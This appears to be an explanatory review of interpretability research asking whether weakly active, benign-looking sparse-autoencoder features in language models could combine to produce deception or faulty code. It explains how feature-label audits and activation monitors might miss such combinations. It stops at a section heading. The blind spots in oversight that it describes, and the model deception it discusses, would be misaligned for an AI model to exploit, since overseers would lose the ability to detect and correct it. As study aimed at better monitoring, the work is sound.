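# Can individually benign features combine to produce deception or errors in language models?

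## The hypothesis and where it came from

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often break a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components called features. They give each feature a short description, then look for descriptions relevant to safety, such as deception or errors in computer code. In June 2024 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, suggested that this approach might miss deception or code errors that come from weak activity in several features at once, because each feature would look harmless on its own. Nobody appears to have tested this idea directly, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies with other aims.

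### Features, activations and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a given token is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

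A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the model's state as a sum of a few such directions. With x for the model's activation vector on one token, the decomposition is

x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and aᵢ is that feature's activation on the token. To compute aᵢ, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces both the squared distance between x and its reconstruction and the total of the activations. The penalty on the total drives most activations to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. The reconstruction error is the difference between x and its reconstruction.

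A case with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let b = (0, 0, 1), and let the dictionary hold three features with directions d₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1). On some token their activations are 1, 1 and 4. The rebuilt vector is then

(0, 0, 1) + 1·(0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1·(0.8, −0.6, 0) + 4·(0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 0, 5)

If the model's real state was (1.7, −0.1, 5), the reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.1, 0). Suppose also that features 1 and 2 each have a maximum activation of 10 across all texts, while feature 3 never goes above 5. On this token, features 1 and 2 are weakly active, at a tenth of their maximum, and feature 3 is strongly active.

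Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

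Training produces a feature's direction, and researchers label the feature afterwards, usually by collecting the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues took the examples they displayed for their features from the 20 texts with the highest activation. To check a label, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the description fitted the text at many different tokens. A label based on the most active texts describes the top of a feature's activation range. In the small example, the labels of features 1 and 2 would come from texts where the activation was near 10, and they might be a poor guide to what an activation of 1 means.

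### The exchange on LessWrong

This gap between the top of the range and the rest was the main complaint in Robert Huben's *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on LessWrong on 3 June 2024 under the name Robert_AIZI. Huben admired much of the work, especially the code-error feature. But he compared naming a feature after its strongest examples to naming water "the drowning liquid", and thought it gave "a false sense of security", since the paper's showpiece, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, was mostly active on text that had nothing to do with the bridge.

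His practical worry was about monitoring. Somebody might find a "code error" feature and shut a system down whenever that feature fires too much. If the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, the monitor will raise constant false alarms. A higher threshold would stop them, but it would also miss some real errors.

One of Huben's earlier co-authors replied in the comments, agreeing that the strongest examples alone are a poor guide. But the co-author argued that the size of an activation does matter, because removing small activations damages the model's predictions less than removing large ones, though it still does some damage. The co-author also gave a reason to understand small activations. Suppose a later feature turns out to be a weighted sum of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. Someone who knows what the bridge feature means only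 when it is strong will understand the later feature only in those cases too.

A commenter on Huben's post briefly suggested that a model might represent deception or a code error in "the lower activations of other features", and that it might deceive or write faulty code because several of those features are active together. The same comment also gives evidence against this hypothesis. When Anthropic removed the code-error feature's contribution while the model processed faulty code, the model predicted an output without an error. That result is hard to reconcile with the error being stored mainly outside that feature.

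Huben addressed the point about weighted sums but not the hypothesis. He suggested interpreting a feature as if it switched on only at about 50% of its maximum, so that the "noisy" low activations are ignored. This would make labels more trustworthy, but if the commenter's hypothesis were right, it would also hide the activity an auditor needed to see.

In the same post, Huben also doubted that SAEs reliably find any particular feature of interest, which bears on whether the idea is plausible. He could match only 7 of 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed from its smallest SAE to a listed feature from the largest. Another commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive, and was 80% confident of finding counterparts for at least some of the missing features with access to the full dictionary. The objection is fair, and the tally probably understates the overlap. Still,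 an SAE that lacks a feature for some concept must either spread that concept over the features it has or leave it in the reconstruction error.

In the numerical example, suppose the direction (1, 0, 0) stands for deception. The dictionary has no feature for that direction, so it expresses 1.6 units of deception as one unit each of features 1 and 2, whose other components cancel. A dictionary with a dedicated feature would rebuild the same vector with a single activation of 1.6, which has a lower penalty than two activations of 1. Training therefore favours a dedicated feature if the concept appears often enough. The claim that "deception is spread over harmless features" can thus be about one dictionary as much as about the model, and it might be false for another SAE on the same layer.

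### What an audit would miss

Early in this line of work, Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the things that a good decomposition would allow. An auditor could read the labels of whatever features are active while the model works, or pick out a few worrying features and set an alert for when any of them activates. Both methods would fail if the hypothesis were true, because the active features would have harmless labels and the worrying features, if the dictionary had any, would not activate.

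Checking combinations instead takes a lot of work. A token with 300 active features has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. A dictionary of 34 million features has more than 500 trillion possible pairs, nearly all of them of no interest. The auditor would need a way to choose which combinations to check, and the labels would not help with that.

The damage would not extend to every method. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, can use the whole vector x, so it does not depend on how an SAE divides that vector.

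### The parts of the claim

The commenter's sentence packs several claims together, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The hypothesis first requires that the features be benign. The comment refers only to "other features", meaning features other than a dedicated one for deception or code errors, but the idea is alarming only if those other features look innocent. A feature can reasonably be called benign if its label describes nothing harmful and changing that feature alone does not produce the harmful behaviour. The second condition is needed because labels can be wrong.

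The hypothesis also requires the features to co-occur, that is, to be active on the same token more often than chance predicts. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens would both be active on about one token in 10,000. Many pairs of features co-occur far more often than chance because of grammar or topic, so co-occurrence alone is weak evidence of deception or errors.

The comment also moves from saying that deception is "represented" in weak activations to saying that those activations cause the model to deceive, which is a separate claim. A classifier that can detect deception from a set of weak activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model's later layers use it. Testing that requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means removing the features' contributions and observing how the output changes.

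Last, the activations must be weak, and it isn't obvious what should count as weak. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, an earlier post about SAEs on a very small model, Pythia-70M, compared four cut-offs. One dropped a fixed number of the lowest activations on each token. Another dropped activations below a set percentage of the feature's own maximum, such as 10%. A quantile rule dropped the lowest tenth of each feature's activations, and a global rule used the same threshold for every feature, such as 0.1. The choice matters because some features' activations are about ten times higher than others' on average, so an activation of 0.5 may be near the top of one feature's range and near the bottom of another's. For the hypothesis, the natural reference point is the feature's own maximum, since the label comes from the texts with activations near that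 maximum.

The commenter makes the strict claim that benign features combine to produce deception or errors while each is only weakly active. A broader claim allows them to combine at any strength. The strict claim implies the broad one, but not the reverse. An experiment that gets harmful output by turning several harmless features up to high values therefore supports the broad claim but provides no evidence about the strict one. Under the broad claim, an auditor may go wrong by reading accurate feature labels separately, whereas under the strict claim the labels may not even apply at the weak activations that matter.

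### Three ways it could be true

The comment does not explain how weak activations would produce the behaviour. At least three mechanisms fit its wording, and each would lead to different experimental results.

On the mislabelling reading, a feature's weak activations mean something that its label omits, so the feature may be badly described rather than benign. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE mixes correlated features together when it lets too few features fire on an average token. A feature labelled for one concept could then partly represent another that tends to occur with it. This result concerns SAE training in general, not deception in particular. If mislabelling is the full explanation, examples from the low end of a feature's range should reveal the missing meaning, and a better label should fix the audit without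 any study of combinations.

According to the summation reading, the labels are roughly right and the harm comes from the features' sum. Each feature's contribution is too weak to matter alone, but the contributions add as vectors, and their sum may point in a direction that later layers treat as deceptive, as with features 1 and 2 in the example. If so, the features' effects should also add up, and removing one feature out of many should remove only its share of the effect.

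This example poses a problem for the strict claim. At its full activation of 10, feature 1 alone contributes 8 units along the supposed deception direction, five times as much as the weak pair together. It should therefore produce more deception than the pair did, and would then fail the definition of a benign feature. More generally, if all the features have similar maxima and are equally aligned with the harmful direction, more than ten of them at a tenth of their maximum are needed to exceed one at full strength. Summing weak activations therefore works best with many features that are each only slightly aligned with the harmful direction.

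On the conjunction reading, the harm arises later in the model, in layers that respond to several features being active together and not to any of them alone. For example, one feature might represent a user who wants reassurance and another a bad test result. Neither is deceptive, but a later layer might turn the pair into a false reassurance. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* makes a related proposal that networks in general store information in how features are integrated as well as in the features themselves. If the conjunction reading is right, removing any one feature from the group should eliminate most of the effect, and the features' separate effects should fall well short of their joint effect.

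Researchers call that shortfall an interaction. For two features, let E₁ and E₂ be the effects of adding each alone and E₁₂ the effect of adding both. The interaction is

I = E₁₂ − E₁ − E₂

Summation predicts a value near zero, and conjunction predicts a large positive one. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes how to measure this. For each prompt, the experimenter removes every possible subset of a chosen group of features in turn, holds the rest of the activation fixed and records the model's response. The paper starts from the premise that the SAE's equation is a sum, but the features' effects on behaviour need not add, because later computation can make features reinforce, suppress or depend on one another.

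How the experimenter scores the response also matters. Suppose a model gives a false answer whenever the total along the deception direction passes 1.5. Features 1 and 2 each contribute 0.8, so neither has a visible effect alone, but together they reach 1.6 and the answer flips. If the experimenter records only whether the answer was false, this looks exactly like a conjunction. A graded measure, such as the log-odds of the false answer, gives a better chance of distinguishing a conjunction from two effects that simply add.

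### What counts as deception or a code error

The words "deception" and "code error" cover several different measurements. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) defines deception as deliberately generating a factually incorrect answer to a prompt that requires a false statement. It tested DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, using 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4 as training data. This definition makes scoring easy, but it also counts a model as deceptive when it is merely following instructions and misleads nobody. A more demanding test gives a model an objective to hide, then compares the answers in which it conceals that objective with those in which it admits it. The two kinds of deception may not involve the same features, so a negative result for one would not rule out the hypothesis for the other.

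A model can also process text about deception without deceiving anyone. When Templeton and colleagues reported features related to deception, they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Similarly, a feature may respond to a bug in code the model is reading, or it may help produce a bug in code the model is writing. The LessWrong comment is about code the model writes.

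A feature's label does not show which of these is happening. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared the features active while a model generated vulnerable code with those active while it generated the same content under a warning. Certain features fired strongly in both cases, and 11 of 47 candidate features remained after a statistical filter for false discoveries. The comparison supports neither the strict claim nor the broad one, because these activations were strong and it did not look at combinations. It does mean that a feature labeled "security vulnerability" may be active when a model is warning a programmer about a flaw. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to score the model's output for false statements or faulty programs.

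## How weak activations could combine, in theory

### Adding up to a harmful direction

The summation reading needs nothing from the model beyond the addition of vectors. Let w be a direction of length one that makes later layers produce deception. Take k features whose decoder directions are at right angles to one another, and suppose that each has a cosine of 1/√k with w. The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles, so here it gives the share of a feature's activation that falls along w. The squares of the k cosines add up to exactly 1, which can happen only if w is itself a combination of the k directions:

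w = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/√k

When all k features are active at strength a, they add the vector a(d₁ + … + dₖ) = a√k · w to the model's state. This vector has length a√k and points along w.

With sixteen features, each feature's cosine with w is 0.25. One feature at strength 1 contributes only 0.25 along w, and most of its vector is perpendicular to w. All sixteen at strength 1 contribute a total of 4 along w, and their perpendicular parts cancel.

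A larger group avoids the problem with the earlier two-feature example, in which one feature at full strength contributed more than the weak pair. If each feature's maximum is 10, any one of the sixteen can add at most 2.5 along w, while the weak group together adds 4. Suppose later layers produce deception only when the component along w exceeds 3. The weak group would then produce deception, but an experimenter could turn any single feature up to its maximum, see no deception and correctly call it benign. The strict claim is therefore at least arithmetically possible.

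Sixteen features are extremely unlikely to all have a cosine of 0.25 to the same harmful direction, w, by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model's activation vector, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. With cosines that small, it would take 256 features at strength 1, all pointing partly towards w, to reach the same total of 4. If a token had 300 active features with random directions, about half would point partly towards w and half partly away, and the total along w would typically be near 0.27. Reaching 4 would therefore require coordination, either from training or from a person choosing the input.

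Someone who chooses the input can make weak activations combine to cause an error, at least in small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposed explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. When features overlap, a neuron that should respond to one of them also receives small stray contributions from others. The neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, is normally negative enough to block them. An attacker can alter the input so that many of these contributions have the same sign and together overcome the bias. In one toy model, with alterations limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. This mechanism closely resembles the summation reading, but it involves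 inputs constructed for the purpose, so it gives little reason to expect the same from ordinary text.

The sixteen weak features together add the same vector, 4w, as a single deception feature at strength 4, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. As in the two-feature example, a dictionary with an entry for w would normally reveal the deception, and so would a probe along w. Pure summation is therefore mainly a problem for auditors with a poor dictionary.

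### Responding only to a combination

Conjunction requires a step that does more than add. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron in this block takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its bias and applies a simple function to the result. One such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a neuron that computes

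ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2.5)

The neuron outputs 0.5 when all three activations are 1. If any two are 1 and the third is 0, the sum is 2 and the output is zero. No single feature or pair has an effect on its own, so the entire 0.5 comes from the interaction among all three.

This neuron detects a conjunction only if activations are either 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each feature can reach 10, so that an activation of 1 is weak. Feature 1 alone then produces an output of 0.5 when it reaches 3, the same as three weak features together, and 7.5 at its maximum, which is fifteen times as much. A neuron that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot distinguish three weak inputs from one strong input. One remedy is to cap each activation first with ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1), which equals a up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. A feature at 10 then counts no more than a feature at 1,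 and only all three features together can pass the threshold of 2.5. The strict claim can therefore hold here too, but the network needs extra neurons, and training must have favored learning them.

Research on computation in superposition, in which a network calculates more quantities than it has neurons, suggests that models could contain a great many conjunctions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either on (1) or off (0). A network could use one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, but it would then need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

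In their alternative, each neuron serves many pairs of features. It connects to a small random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to two particular features shows whether both are on. If they are, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a few may still fire because of other features in their subsets, but this is rare when only a handful of features are on at once, so the average stays near zero. With a bias of −(n − 1), the same design detects whether n features are all on.

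In principle, the design needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features. When the input features themselves overlap in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while the number of pairs grows with its square. These growth rates apply as networks become very large. Shi and colleagues point out that, for the simpler case without overlapping inputs, one factor in the formula is about 25 billion at a million features. The design therefore shows that shared conjunctions are possible, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many neurons they would need.

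In this design, no single neuron represents a given conjunction, so inspecting neurons one by one would not reveal it. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights. A probe might therefore detect "the user wants reassurance and the test result is bad" in a model that never uses the combination.

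Computing a combination takes more network capacity than storing one. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives limits for fixed-depth networks that must be able to carry out any task from certain families, such as arbitrary lists of pairwise ANDs. The number of features such a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially. A harmful conjunction would have to share this limited capacity with useful ones.

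The output of a conjunction becomes part of the next layer's state. In Hänni and colleagues' design, each AND can be read along a direction in the neurons' outputs, so an SAE trained on those outputs could give it its own feature and label. An auditor might then see "false reassurance" directly in the later layer, even if the layer before showed only harmless features. The auditor would still miss the combination if it were too rare for the later SAE's dictionary to include, or if it formed so late that it fed directly into the model's output.

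Trained neurons seem to receive input from several features at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this in a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. At a given neuron and token, the largest single contribution made up 30% of the total input from features on average. When the experimenters kept only that contribution at each neuron in the second layer, they retained just 10% of the performance that the full set gave, so most of the performance depended on the smaller contributions.

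Part of this mixing came from the dictionary and not the model. When training also penalized the smaller contributions, the largest one's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A small contribution to a neuron also does not necessarily mean a weak activation, because a strongly active feature may have only a small weight at that neuron. Having many inputs per neuron does not help the theoretical designs either. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that these designs generally rely on most weights being zero to keep irrelevant features from interfering.

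### Why weak activations should interact least

The main theoretical objection to the conjunction reading comes from calculus. Let f be a graded measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-odds of a false answer, as a function of the activation vector at some layer. Let x₀ be the state without features 1 and 2. Now add both features, scaled by a factor t, and approximate f by a second-order Taylor expansion:

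f(x₀ + t(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂)) ≈ f(x₀) + t(a₁g₁ + a₂g₂) + ½t²(a₁²h₁₁ + 2a₁a₂h₁₂ + a₂²h₂₂)

Here gᵢ is the slope of f along feature i's direction, and hᵢⱼ measures how much the slope along one direction changes as the state moves along the other. Subtracting the effect of each feature alone removes everything except the term that contains both:

I ≈ t²a₁a₂h₁₂

Halving both activations roughly halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter. At a tenth of full strength, the separate effects shrink to about a tenth, a pairwise interaction to a hundredth and a three-way interaction to a thousandth. Interactions should therefore matter least when activations are weak. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* reports results consistent with this. In eight of nine settings, halving the contributions that the experimenters removed brought the joint effect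 closer to the sum of the separate effects.

The same paper proves that there is no interaction whenever the later computation is affine over the states tested, meaning that it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations. If f(x) = c + v·x, feature i contributes aᵢ(v·dᵢ) whatever else is active. A single ReLU neuron is affine on each side of its threshold, so it produces an interaction only if some combination of the features moves its input across that threshold.

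One way around the objection is to use many features, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features. Suppose that 100 features each have a separate effect of 1 at full strength, and that each of their 4,950 pairs has an interaction of 1. At a tenth of full strength, the separate effects total 10 and the interactions total 49.5. As with summation, this works only if something has coordinated the activations, so that most of the interactions have the same sign. With random signs, the interactions largely cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.7.

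The other is a nearby threshold, where the Taylor expansion fails because f bends sharply. If other active features already supply 2.3 to the earlier neuron with a bias of −2.5, three more features at 0.1 each bring the total to 2.6 and the output to 0.1. With only two of them, the total is 2.5 and the output stays at zero. The neuron therefore needs all three weak activations to fire, but 92% of the input needed to reach the threshold came from elsewhere, perhaps from strong features that an auditor could read. The same can happen when a model is almost evenly balanced between a true answer and a false one. Weak features may well change the answer in such cases, though this is a more modest role than the LessWrong comment gave them.

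### Whether training would produce such a code

A network could work this way, but training would not necessarily make it do so. One obstacle is noise. Features in superposition overlap, so measuring the model's state along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues describe how a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes small positive interference but also shrinks the real signal. With a bias of −0.5, an activation of 10 loses 5%, while an activation of 1 loses half. Sixteen separate signals of 1 would lose half their total, whereas a single signal of 4 would lose an eighth. A network that spreads important information over many weak activations therefore loses much of the signal if later neurons have to receive them one at a time. It avoids that loss if a later neuron responds directly to their sum along w, but then w is effectively a feature of its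 own.

False alarms are another obstacle. The sixteen features in the summation example have ordinary uses, and whenever an innocent text activates all of them, the state moves 4 units towards deception. If this happened often in training and made predictions worse, training would tend to reduce the overlap between the directions. Shi and colleagues note that features which rarely occur together can share overlapping directions with little harm, while those that often occur together may need separate ones. The dangerous overlaps should therefore remain mainly among features that rarely occurred together during training.

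An encoding can represent every feature accurately on its own but fail when several are active together. For example, three feature directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When exactly one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers its value perfectly at any strength. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so no readout could distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

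This asymmetry makes the hypothesis more plausible for errors than for deception. An unusual combination of features that training had no chance to correct could produce a faulty line of code, even if the fault was never rewarded. Deception that recurs across many situations and serves a purpose is harder to explain as an accident. Training would have to build the combination and preserve it against the noise, even though a dedicated direction would produce the same behavior more reliably.

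Experiments with toy models suggest that the training objective determines whether a network spreads each computation across several neurons. Shi and colleagues review one by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a network with 50 neurons was trained to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained to minimise squared error, the network computed the function for half the features and not for the rest. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features. Language models are trained with a different objective on a far more varied task, so neither result applies to them directly.

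### The argument from error correction

Small errors can also compound from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues found that simply stacking their AND layers could make the errors grow exponentially with depth, so they inserted an error-correction layer after each one. This layer greatly reduces the interference in the noisy on/off features. With these layers, a network can carry out long computations in superposition on almost all sparse inputs. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, from a separate line of work, corrects an earlier construction with the same problem, in which the errors "blow up too much over multiple layers".

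In a 2024 LessWrong post, Stefan Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that if a real network needs error correction, small movements along a feature's direction should hardly change the network's output. He and others have looked for such flat regions, called activation plateaus, in the language model GPT-2. If language models do remove small activations as noise, a slightly active feature has no effect on later computation, and neither do several such features together.

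Error correction rounds in both directions, which weakens the argument against the strict claim. It pushes values below a cut-off towards zero and values above it towards fully on. The theory does not specify where the cut-off lies relative to a feature's maximum. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the maximum is 10, an activation of 1 is weak by the auditor's standard but counts as fully on for the later layers. Error correction would then provide the capping that the conjunction neuron needed.

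Whether the weak activations can still add up depends on which directions the network corrects. With a cut-off of 2, it would erase all sixteen activations if it corrected each feature separately, but it would keep the activation of 4 along w if it treated w as a feature.

This theory also does not fully match the hypothesis, because Hänni and colleagues assume that every feature is either on or off, which rules out weak activations. They list this assumption as a limitation, since features with a continuous range may be common in real networks. Their results make conjunctions of features more credible in general, and so support the broad claim, but do not cover weak activations.

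### Must deception have a feature of its own?

All these arguments treat features as the basic units of a model's computation, but interpretability researchers disagree about how far that is true. Plenty of evidence supports the modest view that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model computes entirely with such directions and that each has a single meaning a person could name, so a complete list of labelled features would fully describe the model. If this were right, a model that represents deception would have a deception feature, and harmless features could seem to add up to deception only if the list were incomplete.

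Some findings contradict the strong version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

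A point on a circle needs two coordinates. If the days of the week are equally spaced around the circle, starting with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, about 0.62, and differ only in the second. Examining one coordinate at a time would therefore miss information that the model demonstrably uses. This supports the general idea that meaning can lie in a combination, but not the strict claim, because the result does not depend on weak activations and a cluster of weekday features is easy to recognise.

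A deeper objection from critics of the strong feature hypothesis is that a system can behave consistently without representing the rule behind its behaviour anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move because it searched many continuations and that move came out best on average. It need not represent this reason internally. Similarly, a model might mislead users through many small habits, such as agreeing readily and leaving out bad news, without any feature for deception. That would be a form of the broad claim, and a better dictionary would not help find such a feature. But even the chess program must at some point store the result of its search, and a model must likewise select its next word. The objection therefore applies more strongly to finding a feature for the motive or plan than to finding a signal of the false answer itself.

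The activations at one layer are not always enough to determine whether a model uses a combination of features or a single dedicated one. Suppose a model processes three shapes in three colours. It could represent a red triangle with one feature for "red" and another for "triangle", or with a single feature for "red triangle". Representing every coloured shape would take six features the first way and nine the second. An SAE tends to find the sparser description, but the model's later layers may use the other.

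## What weak activations mean and what they do

Weak activations can combine into deception or a code error only if they carry information that their labels omit and the model's later layers use that information. Researchers have studied both conditions, but mostly with harmless subjects such as bridges and weekdays, and often with measures that average over ordinary text.

### What a weakly active feature responds to

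Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is the most discussed example. Templeton and colleagues applied their 0-to-3 rating of labels to roughly 1,000 of its activations. A score of 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text that activated it, 2 that the connection was loose or to nearby words, 1 that it was vague or distant, and 0 that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. Strong activations all fitted the label well, and essentially all of the strongest came from references to the bridge. As activations weakened, scores fell and the texts began to include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

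Strong activations are rare, however, so the same chart can also be read much less favourably. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben estimated by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations and noted that the text at the median activation counts as "irrelevant". He also objected that Anthropic showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength without saying what share of activations fell in each. Another reader would trust the label only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the chart's scale, which also excludes most activations.

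Huben's former co-author suggested weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of 1 and ten of 10, and its label fits only the ten strong ones. The label then covers 10% of the activations by number but 53% by total strength (100 out of 190). The weighted figure better measures how much of the feature's contribution to the model's state the label explains. It offers less reassurance about the hypothesis, which concerns the 47% that the label doesn't explain.

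Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the falling scores, and these have very different consequences for an auditor. A weak activation might indicate low confidence that the concept is present, in which case the label still applies. The feature might respond weakly to related ideas, so a broader label would fit better. The SAE might have separated the features poorly, or overlapping features might interfere with one another. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations, which is the mislabelling reading of the hypothesis.

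The paper does not determine which explanation is right, but it gives one example of a weak activation with an understandable meaning. A feature for transit infrastructure, which responds strongly to trains, tunnels and bridges, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The feature's main concept seems to generalise to things that pass through other things. Even so, the researchers did not expect very weak activations to be "especially meaningful".

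A feature can also be weakly active or inactive on text that fits its label. Huben proposed checking for this by searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation at each occurrence. If the activation were often low, an auditor could not dismiss weak activity as irrelevant, because some of it would occur where the concept is present. For a deception feature, missing actual deception would matter more than false alarms.

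Later evaluations often left out weak activations. Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, compared several types of SAE by scoring 100 features by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. They looked at the strongest examples and at examples from the top seven activation intervals. They omitted the lower intervals partly because low activations look different in each type of SAE, so seeing them would have shown the scorers which type they were judging. They also doubted that it mattered whether low activations had a single clear meaning. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes a labelling method that keeps only the texts on which a feature's activation exceeds a threshold, then drops any feature with fewer than four such texts. A higher threshold gives fewer features with clearer meanings. Good scores from either procedure provide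 little evidence about the weak activations that the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observed in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many features are interpretable only at high activations, and worried that variation in strength could let uninterpretable information be "smuggled in". They therefore trained SAEs with activations of only 0 or 1. These features were easier to interpret, but reconstruction error rose, and more features fired extremely often with no clear meaning. After the researchers adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features fired, ordinary SAEs scored slightly better than binary ones. Removing weak activations therefore seems to have moved much of the uninterpretable information elsewhere. This is some evidence that variation in strength holds real information about the model's state, although it does not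 show what that information is.

### Mixtures with a readable meaning

The clearest evidence that combinations of activations carry meaning comes from Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who looked for features that occur together in the small language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 50 of them, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. They discarded the lowest-scoring pairs until no connected group contained more than 200 features. Most features were left unconnected, but a small fraction formed clusters.

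One cluster in Gemma-2-2b responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has separate features for "some of" and "all of", and both are active on phrases in between. These phrases tend to mean something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. The ratio of the two activations therefore represents a quantity that isn't in either label. But the researchers found that a person who knows the labels in this cluster can generally guess what a mixture means.

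Another cluster, in GPT-2 Small, contains one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that, on its own, looks like a second feature for Tuesday. When the eighth feature is active together with the one for another day, it indicates that the token has no space before it. An auditor who read the labels for such a token might see "Friday" and "Tuesday" and would have no reason to think of spacing. This is a harmless example of the broad claim, since a feature with a sensible label indicates something different in combination with another. It is not clearly a case of weak activation, because the two features are about equally active.

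Mixtures can also reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 Small has features for several uses of "how", including the question "how did you guys meet?" and the statement of degree in "how difficult this issue is". On phrases that could be read either way, such as "how I train you", the activation is split mainly between the features for those two readings, with others in the cluster weakly active. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these patterns could measure the model's uncertainty. They also speculate that features might co-occur when a model is "considering" two courses of action. But if those were an honest and a dishonest answer, at least one of the features would presumably have a label that revealed this.

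The strength of a single feature's activation can also carry extra information. In a cluster for number words in Gemma-2-2b, the activations of two features vary with the size of the number, from "two" upwards. The label "number words" would be accurate but would leave out the size. A feature can therefore be mislabelled because its label omits a quantity, as well as because the feature responds to an unrelated concept at low strength.

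These findings show that features that are active together can carry information jointly, which the hypothesis requires. They do not show that the model uses this information, because the researchers observed the activations without changing them. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers also excluded the weakest activations, those of 1.5 or below, to reduce noise. All of the clusters they describe concern ordinary language.

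The clusters also became smaller and less common as the dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary may have room for one specific feature where a small one needs two general ones, as with the red triangle in the section on theory. Some combinations might therefore disappear with a better SAE. Clarke and colleagues expected clusters caused by ambiguity to be more persistent, since even a large dictionary could hardly have a separate feature for every weighting of two meanings.

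### Patterns that come from the dictionary

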